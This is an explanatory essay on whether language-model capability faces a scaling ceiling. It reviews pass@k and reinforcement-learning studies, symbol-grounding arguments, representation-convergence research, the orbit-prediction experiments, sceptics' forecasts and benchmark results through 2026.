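The usual test relies on a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. To estimate it for one problem, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number of correct ones, c. Then

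pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k attempts contains no correct one.

The measure is ordinary accuracy at k = 1, and at large k it shows whether a model can find a solution at all. Models can rank differently at small and large k, as in this invented example with two problems.

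| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

Training made the model much more useful to someone who wants one answer. It also removed a rare solution that the base model would almost certainly find within 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points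 ahead of its trained version at k = 128. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions did extend what it could solve, which suggests that the limit came from the training method.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. On a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's group therefore read the written working for some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them. Guessing is also less likely to explain their programming results, since a program rarely passes a set of tests by chance.

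A deeper difficulty with pass@k is that k has no natural upper limit. Softmax gives every token some probability, so with enough attempts a base model would produce any solution that fits within its maximum length. Whether a solution is within the base model's reach therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would need about 10³⁰ attempts on average to succeed once. If reinforcement learning raises the chance per step to 99 per cent, the model succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts. For practical purposes this is a new ability, even though the base model could already produce every step.

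Two replies to Yue's group found gains of this sort. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problem. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. On some puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model did well. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, pass@k at large k stagnated or fell, much as Yue's group had found. The starting model had already been trained on a larger model's written reasoning, so the experiment does not compare reinforcement learning with pretraining alone.

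Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested new skills under tighter control in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They invented functions that alter strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. The model first learned each function separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the result of another. Afterwards it could handle longer chains than any it had practised. Practice on single functions did not have this effect, and neither did supervised training on correct solutions to the same combined problems. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, but only if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

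Given that condition, the ceiling argument still partly holds, because reinforcement learning taught the model to combine functions it already knew but did not teach it the functions themselves. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue also varied the pretraining, using small models and artificial arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 when the problems were slightly beyond the base model's ability, but not when the model had already mastered them or when they were far too hard for it. The model could transfer a skill to a new setting only if that setting had appeared in its pretraining data, though about 1 per cent of the data was enough.

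Together, the experiments support a weaker dependence on pretraining than the one in premise 3. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, so a model that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Once a model succeeds occasionally, training can move it to slightly harder problems, and success on those lets it progress to harder ones still. If a necessary ingredient is missing entirely, more reinforcement learning of the same kind may never supply it, but a small amount of the right data can.

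### Reinforcement-learning curves that level off

A separate reason to expect a limit is the shape of the training curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on measuring how accuracy on a fixed set of held-out problems rises with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

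R₀ is the accuracy at the start, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and A is the accuracy the curve approaches. M is the compute at which accuracy is halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, a run that uses ten times M achieves 99 per cent of the gain from R₀ to A. Curves fitted to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, including for one run that lasted 100,000 hours.

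This looks very different from the pretraining laws, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar share of the reducible loss. Part of the difference comes from the measure, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent and its curve has to flatten somewhere, whereas the formula for loss has no upper limit. But the cap on accuracy does not explain why A was well below 100 per cent.

Changes to the training recipe moved the fitted limit, A. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger starting model also raised it, as did larger batches and longer written reasoning, though these last two sometimes slowed early progress. Many other choices affected only how quickly a run approached its limit. A recipe that is ahead after a short run can therefore have a lower limit.

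A plateau in one of these curves is therefore good evidence that more compute will not help that recipe with that starting model and those problems. Someone who fitted only the less precise version would have put the limit at 0.52 and might well have blamed pretraining, when the cause was rounding in the last layer. To show that pretraining sets the limit, an experiment would have to vary the base model while holding the rest of the recipe fixed, and then find that no improvement to the recipe lets the weaker base model catch up.

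## Whether text is enough to represent the world

A language model learns about cats and planets from what people have written about them. Better numerical precision, a different training schedule or a wider network would still leave it learning from text. If the ceiling comes from relying on text, none of these changes can raise it.

The argument is older than large language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from an all-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the reader never reaches anything the symbols stand for. Harnad proposed tying a basic set of symbols to categories learned through the senses. People can then learn other symbols from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

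Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that meaning relates the form of language to something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, and that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning because it has access only to form. Their example is a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer in place of one of them. The octopus can handle small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

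In their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that most of what people know is never put into language, including much of what they know about how objects behave and how to handle them. They conclude that a system trained on language alone would fall far short of human understanding, however long it trained.

### Omission, reference and concepts

These writers support three independent claims. One is that text omits facts. This claim is about information, so the data-processing inequality applies to any fact that is neither written down nor implied by the text.

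Another claim is that text cannot determine which things in the world its words refer to. On this view, even if Harnad's dictionary contained every fact about horses, it would not establish that "horse" refers to horses. The last claim is that prediction does not favour the right concepts. Even if the data fully determine the right concept, the model may learn something else that predicts just as well.

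The octopus example conflates omission with reference. The octopus fails because the islanders' chat contained nothing about bears or sticks. A library contains text about bears, spears and knots, so a model trained on it can give usable advice whether or not its words have meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. More text can fix the octopus's failure, but it may not teach a model to drive, because people rarely write down how hard they press a brake pedal and may not be able to.

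### Structure that text preserves

The usual reply is that the world influences what people write, so patterns in text reflect some of the world's structure. Suppose writers mention the distances between ten cities. There are 45 distances, but drawing the map takes only 17 numbers, because shifting or turning it doesn't change the distances. A reader who has never seen a map could therefore draw one, and could even spot a wrong distance. The distances don't show whether the map is a mirror image. Text about sunrises and coastlines helps settle that, though Harnad could answer that "east" is just another symbol.

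In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier finding that language models place colour words at distances resembling those in human colour perception. They built a second layout from the colours that occur near one another in photographs, and it roughly matched the first.

They propose that this holds generally. Images and text are both projections of one world, and as models grow, their representations should converge on a shared statistical model of it. The mathematical version concerns a learner trained to tell things that occur together from things that do not. Its best possible representation satisfies

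similarity of a and b = ln [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

If dogs and leads each appear in one scene in 100, they would appear together by chance in one scene in 10,000. If they actually appear together in one in 1,000, that is 10 times as often as chance predicts, and their similarity is ln 10, or about 2.3, plus the constant. If every event yields exactly one image and one caption, and no two events share either, these frequencies are the same in images and text, so a perfect learner reaches the same similarities from either medium. But that condition assumes that neither medium omits anything, so the proof is not evidence that text captures everything. Huh and colleagues accept this, and expect agreement to stop rising at a level set by the information the two media share.

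### Measuring the convergence

Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis on about 1,000 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten most similar captions. The score was the fraction of matches the two lists had in common. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, or between one and two shared matches out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether that score reflects strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement.

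Later work has mostly weakened the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Wider vectors produce more chance similarity in a small sample. Deeper models produce more chance matches because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models give 2,304. They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and counting only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence of whole representations then largely vanished. The models still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how near those neighbours were.

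In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) suspected that the sample was too sparse. Among 1,000 captions, two models may pick the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models over ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that work in the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pools. A vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Agreement held steady when the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the pool, so the two kinds of model do share a coarse layout of categories.

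The trend with model strength also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that agreement with the vision model levelled off among recent language models when ranked by reasoning and knowledge tests. The trend partly continued when the ranking used tests closer to next-word prediction. All of these comparisons held the vision model fixed, which may itself limit the agreement score.

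The caption experiment tests most directly whether omission explains the gap between text and image models. If it does, longer captions should close the gap. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the full ordering of similarities, text and image models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from how each model organises information. This is a much weaker finding than a ceiling on capability, because a model that groups cars by make may still encode their pose.

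The most recent re-test partly restores the hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once, the scale (local or global) and the kind of agreement (which items are related or how far apart they are). Its global measure joins all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links two models share. On that measure, agreement generally rose with capability even after Gröger's correction. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. This requirement can be severe, since at one setting a 10 per cent difference in length reduces a shared link's weight to less than a ten-thousandth. Text and image models thus appear to agree increasingly on which items are related, without converging on the distances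 between them.

### Reference, and Kelly's ceiling

These measurements don't establish whether a model's internal states refer to anything in the world, because two systems could arrange their representations in the same way and both lack any tie to it. Kelly's paper on the "Grounding Ceiling" summarises the view of the philosophers Mollo and Millière that an internal state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. Neither condition requires the system to perceive the thing directly, and people refer to places they know only from books in much the same way. If this is right, Bender and Koller's conclusion does not follow from their premise that models are trained only on form, even though the premise is true.

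In *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, Kelly sets that dispute aside and asks about evidence instead. Kelly argues that compression loses the link between a citation such as "Smith (2019)" and what Smith actually found, because that link belongs to a single occasion and does not recur. A model therefore learns what citations look like without preserving what a particular citation points to. A larger model produces more convincing citations by the same process.

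This is too strong as a claim about what a model stores. If Smith's result matters, later papers will repeat it alongside Smith's name, and the pairing will become a recurring pattern. Remembering even a pairing that occurs once lowers the training loss. Whether the model retains it depends on the model's capacity and on how often training repeats the text, both of which are resource limits that scaling can raise.

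The remaining claim is about process. A scholar cites Smith after reading Smith, while a model produces a likely continuation. Kelly says the ceiling is "not a claim about accuracy", so a model could cite every source correctly and still be under it. Kelly also accepts that a search tool provides a real link to a source, but counts the tool as a separate process added from outside. The ceiling then applies to the generator alone almost by definition, and it doesn't imply that a larger system must fail at any particular task. Kelly wants evaluators to ask whether an independent checker can trace an output back to its evidence. A checker could often do that with a correct citation, regardless of how the model produced it.

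### A board the model never saw

Whether prediction leads to the right concepts is easier to test, because researchers can build small worlds in which the data omit nothing. The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, mentioned earlier. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small transformer on sequences of legal moves, without showing it a board or the rules. In 2023 they reported that a simple classifier could determine the state of each square from the network's internal vectors. When they edited those vectors to flip a square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This was strong evidence that a next-token predictor can build a model of the world its tokens describe.

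In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the harder question of whether a network relies on the board position when it learns something new. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 examples and checked its predictions for other games. A network that represents the board should give the same answer to two move lists that lead to the same position. Their transformer chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time, yet it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A network with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

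The pretrained network tended to merge different boards that allowed the same next moves. Its training had most directly rewarded distinguishing boards by their next moves. But it had learned more about the board than those scores indicate. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to report which colour had more tiles, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the network without pretraining.

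### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues used planetary orbits in their main experiment. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained them by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. The experiment was meant to test which kind of knowledge a predictor acquires.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to continue sequences of planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The training data came to 20 billion tokens. The model's predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it had never seen. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

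Then they retrained it to output the gravitational force on a planet,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Across five samples the program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), in which distance plays no part.

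A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so positions alone do not reveal how large the force is. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two known forces from every test system, which left only the distance to account for. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from the same examples in all five samples, so a learner that represented the system in those terms could have done the task. The strange formulas deserve less weight. They do not show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because a search program will fit some formula to any set of bad predictions.

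The result also held when the simulated systems had just two bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion. The formula was wrong again and had the force falling exponentially with distance.

The network was trained on planetary positions computed from Newton's equations, without any text, and it still did not organise what it learned around force. This is the clearest evidence against blaming text for the limits of learned representations.

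Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to give the force at the rest. The prompt called these numbers "outcomes" without saying that they were forces. In the prompt that the paper prints, multiplying each known outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, so dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other position gives the missing value. Most of the models' answers were poor. Many textbooks state the inverse-square law, so its omission from text cannot explain these poor answers either. The test covered only five solar systems, required hundreds of numbers in a single reply, and is weak evidence about newer models.

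### More scale or different data

Vafa's group trained its orbit model at one size, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger one would do better. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes of the model's failure.

One was the tokenizer. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, with a random starting vector. Neighbouring positions therefore began as unrelated symbols, and the network had to learn from data that they were close. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit in space became four fuzzy clusters in its embedding table. Without a good representation of position, it could hardly compute distance, let alone force.

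In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of this learned map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D:

error of the map ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

When the number of bins doubles, keeping the map equally good takes about 2.2 times as much data. Extra width stopped helping beyond about eight dimensions. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 dimensions to 768 made little difference, and additional data brought shrinking gains. Cutting the bins to 128 improved the map dramatically. Changing the input therefore solved a problem that scaling the network had not. This fits premise 3, but more data still helped, so the tokenizer made learning less efficient without strictly preventing it.

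The researchers removed the problem by feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers and adding some noise during training to keep small errors from compounding. The network then predicted better than the tokenized version at every amount of data. It still did not become Newtonian because of the second cause, the length of history it could use.

| Past positions available | Fit to the force | Fit to the ellipse |
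|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The numbers measure how well a simple readout of the network's vectors matches each quantity, with 1 as a perfect match. A network given a long history fitted an ellipse through the past points and continued the curve, while one given only two positions had to work out the force. Every simulated sun had the same pull, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and both networks had enough information to calculate it.

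The network with the longer history also predicted more accurately, so the goal of accurate prediction favoured the Keplerian version. Lengthening the context, a common way to scale a language model, moved the network away from the Newtonian version. Liu and colleagues expect that version to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

Different training data might make a model favor the force law over the ellipse. If nothing disturbs a planet, the ellipse is enough to predict where it will be. If the training data included planets knocked off course, an ellipse fitted to the old path would give wrong predictions after each knock, while the force law would still work. Neither group trained on such data. Human-written text is closer to it than records of undisturbed orbits are, because people use the same concepts for many different purposes.

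### Images, actions and LeCun's alternative

Premise 3 no longer applies in its original form once a developer adds images or a robot's sensors, because the model can then receive facts that text omits, except for whatever the image encoder discards. The sensors also give the model's internal states a more direct causal link to things in the world, which should satisfy Harnad. Huh and colleagues report that OpenAI found that training on images improved a model's performance on text, and they suggest that the main benefit of such data may be efficiency, because a text-only model would eventually reach the same representation. The re-tests make it less likely that a text-only model would do so for fine detail.

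LeCun thinks the change is necessary. Transformer reports that in 2025, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". He proposes a design called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A language model predicts the next token and an image generator predicts pixels, but a JEPA compresses its input into an abstract state and predicts the next state, discarding unneeded detail. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts, observes the consequences and learns from them. His new company, AMI Labs, aims to build models that predict the effects of actions.

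This proposal addresses which concepts a model learns as much as what text leaves out. A JEPA is designed to discard information, on the theory that predicting every detail teaches the wrong things. Acting should help too, because an agent that pushes objects around produces the disturbances that a record of undisturbed orbits lacks.

The results so far are modest. A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version for video, moved specified objects it had not seen before. According to Transformer, planning by simulating actions still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. The robot result is evidence that the method can learn something useful about physical objects, but the robot was not compared with a language model given the same cameras and practice.

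Experience does not guarantee efficient learning either. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, while a teenager gets 50 hours of supervised practice. The system can drive, and its sensors supply information that driving manuals leave out. But it still needs vastly more practice than a person does, which suggests a difference in how the two learn that data richer than text has not removed.

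## Predicted ceilings and what happened to them

Sceptics have predicted limits to scaling since at least 2022, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. Some predicted that models would soon stop improving much. Others predicted only that scaling alone would not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Rapid progress refutes the first prediction but not the second, because the progress may have come from something other than scale, or may stop before AGI.

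### Marcus's forecasts from 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", citing research in which models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also argued that scaling laws measure word prediction rather than comprehension, and that they are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.

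Because the forecast says "perhaps", later results can't refute it outright, but they do bear on two of the weaknesses he listed. Reasoning improved a great deal. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an article about an annual survey of the field, reports that models reached 93 per cent in 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with an expert baseline of 81.2 per cent. Common sense is less reliable. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In a test of 53 models, each given one try, 42 recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash.

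Marcus later told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that the 2022 essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". That description omits the essay's suggestion that the limits might already be close, which fared badly. The essay's argument that AI would also need symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary programs perform, has done better. Dubach points out in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that leading developers now let their models run Python code, although calling a program as a tool is a looser combination than the hybrid systems Marcus had in mind.

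In another post, Marcus raised the possibility of a compute shortage. He cited a manuscript he was contributing to, which estimated that scaling models up to BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, would take just over a quarter as much electricity as the United States consumed in 2022. An estimate like this extrapolates from a single method. If developers later succeed with a different one, the estimate no longer matters, even if it was correct.

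By February 2025, the claim had changed. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that "pure scaling has not worked", meaning that about half a trillion dollars of investment had not produced AGI. He expected test-time compute, which lets a model reason for longer before it answers, to help for a while on some problems. But he thought it would work mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data, and he doubted the gains would extend to the open-ended real world.

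The same article includes forecasts by optimists. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared "The Game is Over!" and said the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025, but this did not happen.

In his 2026 post *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus wrote that he had always said scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". The title makes a stronger claim than the remarks he quotes, in which Altman bet that researchers could find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. Such an architecture could exist even if AGI doesn't require it and current architectures are still improving.

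### Narayanan and Kapoor, Sutskever and Hooker

In June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI Scaling Myths", and the blog post *Problems with so-called AI scaling laws* (2024) reproduces its introduction. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They were much more cautious about timing, writing that a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling might remain, or none.

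Narayanan and Kapoor argued that scaling laws predict loss, but that nothing comparable predicts when new abilities will appear. If models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once the data cover every task they ever will. Narayanan and Kapoor leaned towards this view but called the evidence incomplete. They also expected that only a few fields, possibly including code generation, would allow large gains from self-play, in which a system generates its own training examples, as game-playing programs do.

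Late in 2024, news reports claimed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought it was too early to declare model scaling dead, so they were not predicting that progress would stall.

Transformer quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that 2020 to 2025 was the age of scaling, and that the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This is a claim about where the next gains will come from, and it isn't a stall forecast either. It is very hard to test because developers do research and scaling at once, for example by running a new training method on ten times as many processors.

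Sara Hooker, another computer scientist, has made the most detailed case that size matters less than it used to. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger models are always better, because some policies single out models by their training compute. In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. As Dubach recounts, her examples include the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which outperforms the 180-billion-parameter Falcon, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, which outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. She found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard for open models.

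These examples show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to performance. They are weaker evidence about compute, because a small model may have trained on far more text. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With the ratios of tokens to parameters given earlier, that comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 7 × 10²³ for the small Llama 3 model. GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters but used less than half the compute. Part of what Hooker describes as the death of scaling is therefore a shift from adding parameters to adding data.

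Although her essay's title suggests a stall, she expects progress to continue by other means, including using more computation when a model answers and training on data that developers generate for a specific purpose.

### The AI100 report and forecasts that are still open

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert assessment every five years. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, one of the main points of the November 2026 edition is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, explains that new high-quality data are running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much.

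Both constraints are resource limits, so they don't support a structural ceiling. The panel also did not forecast a slowdown. It expects further progress to come from better algorithms, more compact models and longer reasoning. It describes the pace of the past five years as unprecedented and says that, if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising. Hooker was one of the panel's 12 members, so the report is not fully independent support for her essay.

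Other forecasts cannot be checked yet. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that adding compute and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. The forum post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives AGI a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 before the end of 2032, on the grounds that current systems learn slowly and inefficiently and that scaling will not fix this.

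Some arguments against strong scaling, the view that much larger versions of current systems would be enough for AGI, don't include a date for the predicted ceiling. In one online exchange, a sceptic argued that predicting words is a different skill from doing original science. The sceptic also argued that human thought combines discrete concepts according to rules, and that gradient descent is unlikely to find representations of that kind.

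A critic replied that the same arguments would wrongly rule out human intelligence, so they should not count as evidence against machines. Human brains learn to repeat whatever led to food, sex and other rewards, which is also a different skill from doing science, yet people do science. The sceptic answered that brains probably do not learn by gradient descent, so an argument about what gradient descent finds does not apply to them.

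The critic's reply works well against the argument from word prediction, because it shows that a narrow goal can produce broad abilities. It works less well against the argument about gradient descent, which depends on a real difference between brains and networks. The sceptic accepted that language models are already strong and general, and that with enough data they can perform well on familiar kinds of problem, but still had doubts about unfamiliar problems and the amount of data needed. No benchmark result can settle those doubts unless the sceptic names a task and a model size at which failure should occur.

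### The measured record

The stall forecasts can be compared with four measures of the leading models.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's 50 per cent time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
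| ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the best score was 17 points higher by September 2026, which is about the same rate. The scale has no natural unit, and equal gains need not be equally useful, but the scores show no apparent stall.

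The index rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which also conflicts with Marcus's judgement, reported by Dubach, that the improvements were only marginal.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, about 60 times GPT-4's, and reports that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by other organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time at about four months. As shown earlier, small gains in reliability per step can produce large gains in task length, so this rise does not require an equally steep fall in errors.

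METR warns against reading too much into the latest values. In March 2026, it corrected a modelling choice, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. That is about a month's progress at one doubling every 89 days, so the correction barely affects the trend. More seriously, METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and if later models appear to level off, the cause may be that the tasks are too short.

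FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. The two scores in the table come from different versions. The original had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early models' low scores may therefore be due to errors in the test. But the change of version cannot explain most of the rise, because Astra's score corresponds to about 42 correct answers, which would be 84 per cent even out of the original 50. According to the technology site QbitAI, Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

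ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best models scored no more than 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, so the March scores were not a ceiling.

A steep rise in benchmark scores does not always show an equal rise in capability. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in a year. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, so good programming alone is unlikely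 to produce a score close to 100 per cent. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

Progress has also been uneven. R&D World reports that the best model in the 2026 AI Index read analogue clocks correctly 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people. On PaperArena, a test of research skills, the best system scored 38.8 per cent and experts with doctorates scored 83.5 per cent. Marcus's point about verified training data might explain the research result, because research is hard to check automatically. It cannot explain the clock result, because a program can draw a clock showing any time and check the answer. The clock errors could come from the image encoder, as in the example of two photographs with the same vector, or from too little training on clocks.

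The latest models continue this mixed pattern. In the December 2026 newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical respects, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most work. This is one user's judgement, but benchmarks of difficult problems could easily miss a decline in practical usefulness.

### Where the gains came from

Progress continued, but that does not show that scaling caused it. In September 2025, Epoch estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which suggests that progress did not always require more training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws.

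The loss figures OpenAI published for its base models support the same conclusion. These figures, described at the start, differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5, released between the two, could complete tasks about 60 times as long as GPT-4 could. A small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in capability, so pretraining may have contributed more than the figures suggest, but it would be surprising if it accounted for most of a gain that large.

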